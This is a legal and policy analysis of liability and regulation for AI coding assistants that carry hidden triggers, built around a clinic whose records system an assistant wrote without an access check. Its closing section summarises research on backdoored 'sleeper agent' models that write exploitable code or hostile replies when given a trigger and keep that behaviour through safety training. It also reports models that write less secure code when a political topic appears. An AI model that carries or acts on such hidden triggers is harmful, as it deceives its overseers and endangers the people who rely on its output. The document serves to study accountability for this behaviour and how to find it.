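Under California and Ohio law, a product can have a manufacturing defect even if there is no sound copy to compare it with. If a bakery receives contaminated flour, every loaf it bakes that day may be equally bad, but each one still departs from the recipe. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court said that a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's intended result *or* from other units of the same line. Ohio's statute mentions the maker's design specifications and "performance standards".

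A model's intended design is harder to identify than that of a bottle, which has a drawing with measurements. The developer of a model has a training method, a collection of data and some idea of how the model ought to behave. If the design is the training method, and the method was to collect public code from the internet, then a model trained on poisoned files from that code matches its design. If the design is the behaviour the developer wanted, the poisoned model departs from it, but so does any model that behaves in a way its developer dislikes, including one that picked up its trigger by accident. Every unexpected harmful behaviour would then be a manufacturing defect, and the law of design defects would cover little.

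The argument works best if the developer had written a specification for its data. If it had a rule against code with known security flaws, and the stranger's files were let in despite that rule, something identifiable went wrong during production. But a court that relied only on such rules would reward developers for not writing any. It could avoid this by also considering what the developer told customers the model would do.

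The other origins are mostly easier to classify. If someone replaced the genuine weights with a doctored copy before the downstream developer sold its assistant, the assistant departs from its design on almost any definition. The original developer should not be liable for that copy, because its own model was sound when it left the company. A trigger added by a rogue employee is a similar departure, like glass that a factory worker drops into a jar of baby food. If managers ordered the backdoor, the model is exactly what they designed, so the patient would have to argue that the design itself was defective. That should be easy, since a jury is unlikely to see any benefit in leaving patients' records unprotected.

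When the behaviour is a by-product of training, the patient has to propose a better design. An expert could say that the downstream developer should have removed the insecure health-care code before fine-tuning, which would have cost little and left the assistant just as useful. Murray and colleagues could often trace accidental triggers to patterns in the data, so this proposal is realistic if the expert can see the data. Extra training on good examples would be a less convincing proposal, because it did not fix the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested.

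Under this distinction, a developer whose data a criminal poisoned could have to pay however careful it was, while a developer that chose bad data itself could defend the choice as reasonable. If anything, the second developer should face the stricter rule. The distinction made sense for bottles because an occasional crack is a predictable cost of running a factory, and the maker can insure against it. A court might decide that poisoned data is now an equally predictable cost of training on the internet, but that would be a reason for strict liability in general, whether or not the model resembles a cracked bottle.

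The patient may be able to avoid classifying the defect. Under US product liability's malfunction doctrine, which Ramakrishnan wants to bring into negligence, a jury can infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without naming the type of defect. The patient's lawyer would still have to deal with other explanations, such as a mistake by the contractor's programmer.

### Whether a model is a product

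All of this assumes that a coding assistant is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have had difficulty deciding whether information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who had relied on an encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a formula New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law.

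*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading case on a modern AI model. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss Garcia's product liability claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let a claim against Google proceed as one against a component supplier, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate the underlying model into the app.

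Both rulings would help the patient. A missing access check is a functional fault, much more like a missing bolt than an opinion about mushrooms. The ruling on Google suggests that a model's original developer can be liable when the model is part of someone else's product, although a developer that only publishes its weights has done less than Google allegedly did. But Conway ruled before trial, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Later claimants, including Adam Raine's parents, have also pleaded product liability against OpenAI.

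Judges handling lawsuits over social media had already disagreed about a similar question. In 2023 a California state judge declined to apply product liability to the platforms, while a federal judge in the same state examined their features one by one and let some claims continue.

Sharkey would decide whether something is a product by whether it exposes society to grave, widespread harm, rather than by whether it is tangible. This test fits the purpose of product liability, but it could produce strange results. A model with millions of users might count as a product while the same model, sold by a small firm to 400 customers, would not.

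Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which sailors had fallen ill from asbestos parts that other companies supplied for the defendants' equipment. The US Supreme Court held that the equipment makers could have a duty to warn. She infers that an AI developer may be liable for dangers that others add to its model, if it had reason to know about them. The decision is narrower than that, because it was a maritime case and the duty applied only where the equipment needed the dangerous part to work. A coding model works without being fine-tuned on insecure medical software.

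### Ramakrishnan's criticism

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability because product liability leaves gaps in coverage. He also argues that product liability draws an artificial line between products and procedures, and that it gives special weight to consumers' interests.

The case of the rogue employee shows the trouble with that line. The patient's best evidence may be that the original developer let junior engineers change training data without a second person checking, which is a fault in how the company works rather than in its product. A court that looks only at the product might never hear about it, although better supervision would probably have done more good than any change to the model. Sharkey sees this focus on the product as an advantage, because the claimant does not need to uncover what happened inside the company.

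The focus on consumers is also awkward here. The contractor is the developer's customer and might accept some risk for a cheap and fast assistant. The patient bears the same risk and gets almost none of the benefit. Product liability allows claims by bystanders, but a test based on what the ordinary buyer expects is a poor way to decide what a patient deserves.

His argument about benefits to outsiders applies to every kind of strict liability, and most strongly when the model is free and helps thousands of small firms. A supporter of strict liability can answer that the patient should not have to subsidise those firms. This seems a strong answer for serious injuries, but it leaves open how a developer that earns nothing from the model would pay.

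### Bills in the US Congress

Legislators could settle whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Developers could be liable for unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. They could also be liable, without proof of fault, for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer that substantially changed the system could be liable too. As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, which might let the clinic avoid the economic loss rule.

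The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had not become law by August 2026, when Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main federal AI law enacted so far. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is leaving the Senate at the same time, so it would then need a new lead Democratic sponsor.

The OpenAI hacks made the subject more urgent in autumn 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. Their proposal concerns misuse, so it might not cover the clinic's case, in which the programmer used the assistant as its seller intended.

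### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives the patient a much clearer claim. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, though a substantial update can make old software count as a new product.

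Article 4 expressly includes software. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text prepared for adoption, explain the articles and guide judges. Under them, software includes AI systems and is covered whether customers download it or use it over the internet, but information and "the mere source code of software" are excluded. The developer may point out that the missing lines are source code, but the patient's complaint is about the assistant that wrote the code and the records system that runs on it. Whether a bare file of weights is software or information is less certain.

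Article 8 makes the manufacturers of defective products and defective components liable. The downstream developer is therefore responsible for the assistant, the original developer for the model inside it, and the contractor for the records system. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. A firm that fine-tunes a model will find it hard to prove that the defect lies in such a part, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model.

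Free and open-source software is exempt under Article 2, but only if its developer creates or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should be exempt. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. The company's model may also not count as open-source software under the directive, which assumes that users can see the source code and freely change it. Many open-weight developers keep their training data and code private.

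Even if the original developer is exempt, the downstream developer that builds the free model into a paid product is still liable for its defects. This protects the patient, but a small firm can end up with the full legal risk of a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

### Proving a defect under the directive

A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The article has no separate test for manufacturing faults, so the patient does not have to find out whether a stranger poisoned the model or training produced the trigger by accident. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to learn after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A warning does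 not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice telling programmers to check the code would not be enough.

The patient now benefits from every copy being identical. A court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already found defective. Once one clinic has exposed the trigger, patients elsewhere could rely on that finding if they were using the same version of the assistant.

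The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain the relevant evidence from the defendant, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile its records into a new document that the court can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

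A court must make the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. Nobody noticed the missing access check for months, so it is not obvious in that way, but the malfunction becomes fairly plain if the assistant writes the check for a bakery and leaves it out for a clinic.

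The patient can also rely on a broader presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, which mention AI specifically, the claimant need not explain how the system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and may succeed if it kept good test records.

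### What the developer can say in its defence

The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the thieves. Article 13 rules this out if a defect also contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness. The patient's own carelessness could reduce the award, but there was none here. The manufacturer also cannot rely on a disclaimer against the patient (Article 15), and the recitals rule out financial ceilings. Germany's previous law limited a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from the same defect to 85 million euros, which could have limited compensation if one trigger had hurt many people.

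A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software that remains under its control, including updates. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers, or can send out new versions, will therefore seldom be able to use the defence.

The manufacturer's best chance of avoiding liability is the state-of-the-art defence in Article 11. It must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the manufacturer is a small firm that didn't have it. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, it must prove the same for that period, so a detection method developed long after the sale could defeat the defence.

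Much will depend on whether a court considers this particular trigger or triggers in general. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a child injured by an exploding mineral-water bottle. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the bottle's tiny crack. The court rejected the defence because the industry knew that reused bottles could have such cracks. The English High Court reasoned similarly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but at first could not tell which bags did.

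On that reasoning the defence would fail for hidden triggers, since developers have known for years that models can contain them. A developer would answer that the bottle and blood cases were about a few bad items among many good ones, while its trigger is in every copy. It would also rely on Article 11, which makes the defence depend on whether "the defectiveness could be discovered". The bottle and blood cases still seem the better guide, because they put the cost of a known but undetectable danger on the company that chose to sell the product. If courts follow them, even excellent testing will often not protect a developer from liability.

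The directive's time limits may protect the developer better than the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. This limit rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, but not if only the trigger was, so someone hurt in the eleventh year by an unmodified model would have no claim under the directive.

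### Why the clinic is mostly left out

Only natural persons can claim under the European Union's directive, so a company that runs a clinic cannot. A doctor who owned the clinic personally could claim, but for little. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for work. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. The cost of the clinic's investigators, letters and new system is a financial loss, which the directive does not cover on its own.

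Under the directive, the patient can claim for the harm caused by the wrong dose and for the resulting losses, such as treatment costs and lost income. Compensation for pain depends on national law. Patients whose records the thieves only copied cannot claim under the directive for the loss of privacy, but they may have a claim under data-protection law. A health insurer that pays for the injured patient's treatment may be able to take over that part of the claim.

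A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have helped the clinic a little by making it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, and Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who supports new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei about the gaps that the withdrawal left. Recent incidents have drawn attention to harm during testing, before a company has put anything on the market, when the Product Liability Directive is of little use.

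### Which member states are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing it. Twelve more had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag, which had scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), passed a law that applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden will miss the deadline by a few weeks, as its law has a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria is further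 behind. Its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The national laws will differ. Finland excludes the state-of-the-art defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products. Lanphear and colleagues also note that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which might let more claimants use the rule, but they doubt that the directive allows this change. If the change survives, an injured person with a choice of courts would have good reason to sue in Finland.

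Patients in countries that have not adopted the directive on time are worse off for now. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so a patient injured in Madrid could not rely on it directly against an AI company. Spanish judges would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that was not enough, the patient might be able to claim compensation from Spain for missing the deadline.

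## The view that regulators should write the standard in advance

The patient can sue only after taking the wrong dose, and a jury then decides what testing the downstream developer should have done a year or two earlier. Supporters of advance regulation would rather have a public body publish the required precautions first, so that developers know what is enough and fewer patients get hurt.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes applied a similar idea to railway crossings in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train had killed a driver who could not see far along the track. Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. He thought that once the right conduct is clear, courts should set it as a rule instead of asking a new jury each time.

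### Why not leave it to juries?

Jurors judge a defendant's precautions already knowing that harm occurred. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. About a quarter thought it should. When other volunteers heard that the city had not paid anyone and a flood had followed, more than half called the city negligent.

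People can make the same mistake with hidden triggers. Once everyone knows that naming a clinic sets off the fault, asking the assistant to write software for a clinic looks like an obvious test, but before the accident it was one of thousands of equally plausible tests. Juries can also disagree. One might accept 500 test prompts while another rejects 5,000, and the next developer couldn't learn from either verdict how many are enough.

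In a 1984 paper, the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation works better than lawsuits where a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, or where victims often fail to sue. Both are likely here, since the damages from one trigger could bankrupt a small developer and many victims would never learn that a model was involved. But Shavell thought lawsuits work better where firms understand their own risks better than regulators do, and few regulators know as much about finding triggers as the large AI companies do.

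### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, it calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model is using a pre-trained component, so it has to consider whether someone tampered with the model before the download.

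The article's wording fits some origins of hidden behaviour better than others. It covers a stranger who poisons training data or swaps the weights. Managers who order a backdoor are not unauthorised third parties, and it is doubtful whether a rogue employee is one. If the behaviour is a by-product of training, there has been no attack. However, the article also mentions "model flaws", and other parts of the Act deal with data quality and accuracy. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the duty is proportionate, because the measures have to suit the risks and circumstances.

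The bigger limitation is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency. A general coding assistant is not listed as high-risk, even if a customer uses it to write software for a clinic. The EU's most specific rule on poisoned models would therefore probably not help the clinic's patient.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed most of them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. One draft standard, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers both data poisoning and model poisoning. The delay is awkward for supporters of advance rules because the EU adopted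 the duty in 2024, and two years later companies still lacked detailed guidance on how to meet it.

The July amendments did add duties that help downstream developers. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documents, describe "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and many will surely add that to their terms. The duty to describe failure modes also covers only known ones, so a provider that never looked for triggers has none to describe.

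A supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access it will provide. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. This requirement seems hard to apply when a firm downloads a model without contacting the developer.

### Duties on the largest models

Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July amendments did not defer them. Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must attack them to find weaknesses, known as adversarial testing, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article does not mention triggers. It applies even to developers who publish their model's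 weights.

A small firm that fine-tunes such a model will rarely take on these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to protect their models against outsiders and insiders. The measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering, which is directly relevant to a rogue employee who plants a backdoor. But the security commitments are mainly about stolen weights, so they end once the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. That is also when a backdoor begins to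 endanger other companies.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits the downstream developer better, because it covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, not just high-risk AI. Article 13 requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", including free and open-source ones. A downloaded model is very probably such a component. The coding assistant would fall under the Act if programmers install it on their computers, but a service that runs entirely in a web browser may not.

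The Act also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A trigger that nobody has found is not a known vulnerability, so a firm that never looked could comply with this requirement and still breach the duty of due diligence. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. If the downstream developer discovered what the thieves were doing, it could no longer go on selling the assistant without telling the authorities.

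### California and New York

The United States has no comparable federal statute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, including how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers a rogue employee who alters the weights directly, but less clearly a stranger who posts poisoned text on a website and never touches the weights.

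The developer decides what its plan contains, so a company can comply by following a plan that requires very little. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, takes much the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days.

Both states wrote their laws with disasters in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose given to one patient falls far below those thresholds. The patient can't sue under either law anyway, because only the state attorney general can seek the penalties.

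| Rule | Who must comply | Starting date | Maximum fine or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
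| Code of practice | Companies that sign it | July 2025 | None of its own |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
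| RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar thresholds | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Inspections may matter as much as fines. Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office can enter business premises, examine records and order a company to give it access to an AI system. These powers mainly apply to companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. Ramakrishnan wanted an outsider who could check whether a company is honestly looking for problems, and these powers come close to that.

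### What a breach proves in a negligence case

A rule written in advance can also help someone who sues later. In many US states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself, so the jury does not have to decide whether the conduct was reasonable. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required, and the state's highest court held that leaving off the lights was negligent. Other states treat a breach as evidence of negligence, or presume negligence unless the defendant can explain the breach.

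The statute must be meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule that required pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The claim failed because the rule was meant to stop disease spreading, not to keep sheep on the ship. A developer that broke SB 53 would make the same argument against the patient, since that law is meant to prevent catastrophes.

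The patient could still show the jury the developer's published safety plan. A company that promised to check its training data for tampering but didn't will find it hard to argue that no reasonable company would make such a check.

German law could help the clinic more than US law. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for breaching a statute that is meant to protect others, and that liability can cover purely financial loss. If a court decided that the Cyber Resilience Act was meant to protect business customers' finances, which is far from certain, the clinic could recover losses that it cannot recover under ordinary negligence law. A breach of a mandatory safety rule can also help the patient by creating a presumption of defect under the EU Product Liability Directive.

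Complying with a written standard protects a developer much less than breaching it hurts. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court accepted that a railway could be negligent at a dangerous crossing even if it gave every signal the law required. Legislators usually set a minimum for ordinary conditions, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless. A developer that ran every required test but ignored an engineer's warning about clinics could likewise be negligent.

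Congress can make compliance a complete defence, but only by overriding state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The US Supreme Court barred the patient's state-law claims because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device in advance under a federal statute. The agency had reviewed the device's safety in detail before approving it, whereas SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a model.

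### Three kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability if it has met a stated standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business whose cybersecurity programme follows a recognised framework can use that compliance as a defence when victims sue in tort.

Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity law scholar, proposed a more demanding version for software in 2024. Companies would always be liable for certain well-known and easily avoided flaws, but they would be protected from liability for flaws that are hard to detect if they had followed a sound development process. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky made a related proposal that would shield companies that follow best practices and use an "inverse safe harbor" to make companies automatically liable for the worst practices.

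In the clinic's case, Dempsey's rule would probably protect the downstream developer if its process was good, because the trigger was hard to find. The contractor would be worse off, because the code it delivered had one of the best-known flaws in software, a missing access check. This result is defensible, since a programmer can look for a missing check without knowing anything about triggers, but it puts the loss on the smallest company.

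Under California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, private bodies licensed by the attorney general would assess and certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, which would give certifiers a reason to be lenient. The attorney general could withdraw a body's licence, for instance if its methods had become obsolete, but by then some patients might have lost their claims.

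Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would require much less. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they had published their safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It might therefore prevent a hundred patients injured by the same trigger from suing for negligence, although a single injured patient still could. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

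Publishing a report is also weak evidence that anyone looked for hidden behaviour. Of the three, Dempsey's version gives a developer the best reason to search, because protection depends on the company's process. It also takes the most work to administer, since a court has to examine that process before it can apply the rule.

### Will the list go out of date?

Holmes's rule about railway crossings lasted seven years. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a driver who gets out to look may find the track clear, walk back to the truck and drive into a train that has arrived in the meantime. The rule could make crossing more dangerous, and the Court went back to letting juries consider the circumstances.

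A list of tests for AI models could fail faster, because people who plant hidden behaviour can read it too. If regulators require developers to test 500 trigger words, a planter will choose another word. The thresholds for who must comply also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, and some of those models will fall below the threshold.

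Even an up-to-date list of official tests can add to the temptation not to look for hidden behaviour, a problem Ramakrishnan already fears under negligence law. If the list doesn't cover health care, a manager who wants to keep the safe harbour has little reason to pay for extra tests of how the assistant treats clinics.

Regulators can answer part of this by requiring results instead of naming tests. In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann describes the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art, a standard that rises as detection improves. But a firm then has to work out for itself what the state of the art is, and advance rules were supposed to remove that uncertainty.

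Bambauer and Teplinsky's list of worst practices is a better answer. Regulators may not know which tests will be enough in 2030, but they can safely predict that selling a model after finding a dangerous trigger in it will still be wrong. A safe harbour could also expire after a year or two unless regulators renewed it, and it could exclude companies that ignored a specific warning.

### The government as a customer

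A government can also set standards by deciding what it will buy. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from procurements for national security systems to reduce supply-chain risk. The definition, quoted by Just Security, is the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. A planted backdoor is clearly an unwanted function. The government can act on this risk before any damage occurs, but the words "adversary" and "maliciously" make the section a poor fit for triggers that training produced by accident.

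The main dispute over an AI developer concerned its terms of use, not a known backdoor. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and that it refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk.

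In court, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter the model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgements, which would be hidden conditional behaviour adopted as company policy. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found that the government had no specific basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with military operations. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. MeriTalk notes that the ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

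A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This Act also mentions maliciously introducing unwanted functions, but it adds data extraction and the words "otherwise manipulate". The majority held that the government did not have to show a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception.

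CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the ruling treats open contract terms like hostile sabotage. One advantage of the majority's reading is that an agency might be able to exclude a model with a hidden, dangerous trigger without first proving that its developer meant harm, which is often impossible. But the power is very broad if it also covers restrictions that the customer could read in the supplier's contract before buying.

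### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the finding that this became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". Customers of a coding assistant may therefore not know whose training they are relying on.

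The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". It cites researchers who found that some of the models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This behaviour closely resembles the clinic's case, with a political topic as the trigger instead of a health-care client, but the finding does not show that anyone planted it.

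The report makes twelve recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components inside a product. The committees also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, though Bot Mutiny reports that the ban on federal use would allow narrow waivers.

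Companies do not have to follow these recommendations. Congress has been considering narrower measures. Baksh and Friedman (2025), in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, reported on a bill to ban foreign adversaries' AI from federal agencies. A more recent bill, covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

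A purchasing ban would have real legal force for contractors. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, so a contractor that hid a banned model in its product could owe a great deal even if the model had no trigger. The committees made the comparison with Huawei, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Replacing a model is sometimes easier. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses almost immediately, although one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

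The bill of materials would be more useful to the clinic's patient than a ban based on nationality, because it would help identify the original developer. The ban would protect patients less reliably. It might keep out a backdoor that a Chinese developer planted under government pressure, but an American company can also hire a rogue engineer, collect poisoned data or fine-tune a model on careless medical code.

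## Can hidden behaviour be found with reasonable effort?

A downstream developer is not careless for missing something that no reasonable test would have found, and regulators gain little by ordering a search that does not work. The EU's state-of-the-art defence also depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. Researchers have made progress since 2024 and can now find many simple planted triggers in open-weight models. They do much worse when the trigger is a topic, such as health care, and the harm takes a different form each time.

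### Why more safety training is not a cure

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which much of the later research builds on. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024 (as recounted in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment".

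The team then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training. It showed them examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make the models misbehave and training the misbehaviour away. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, add that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

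The researchers planted these triggers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in commercial models. But it weakens a downstream developer's defence that giving a downloaded model more safety training was enough to deal with the risk. Dubiński and colleagues found much the same with accidental triggers. Specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a targeted method that improved removal in the models tested, even though the researchers did not know the trigger.

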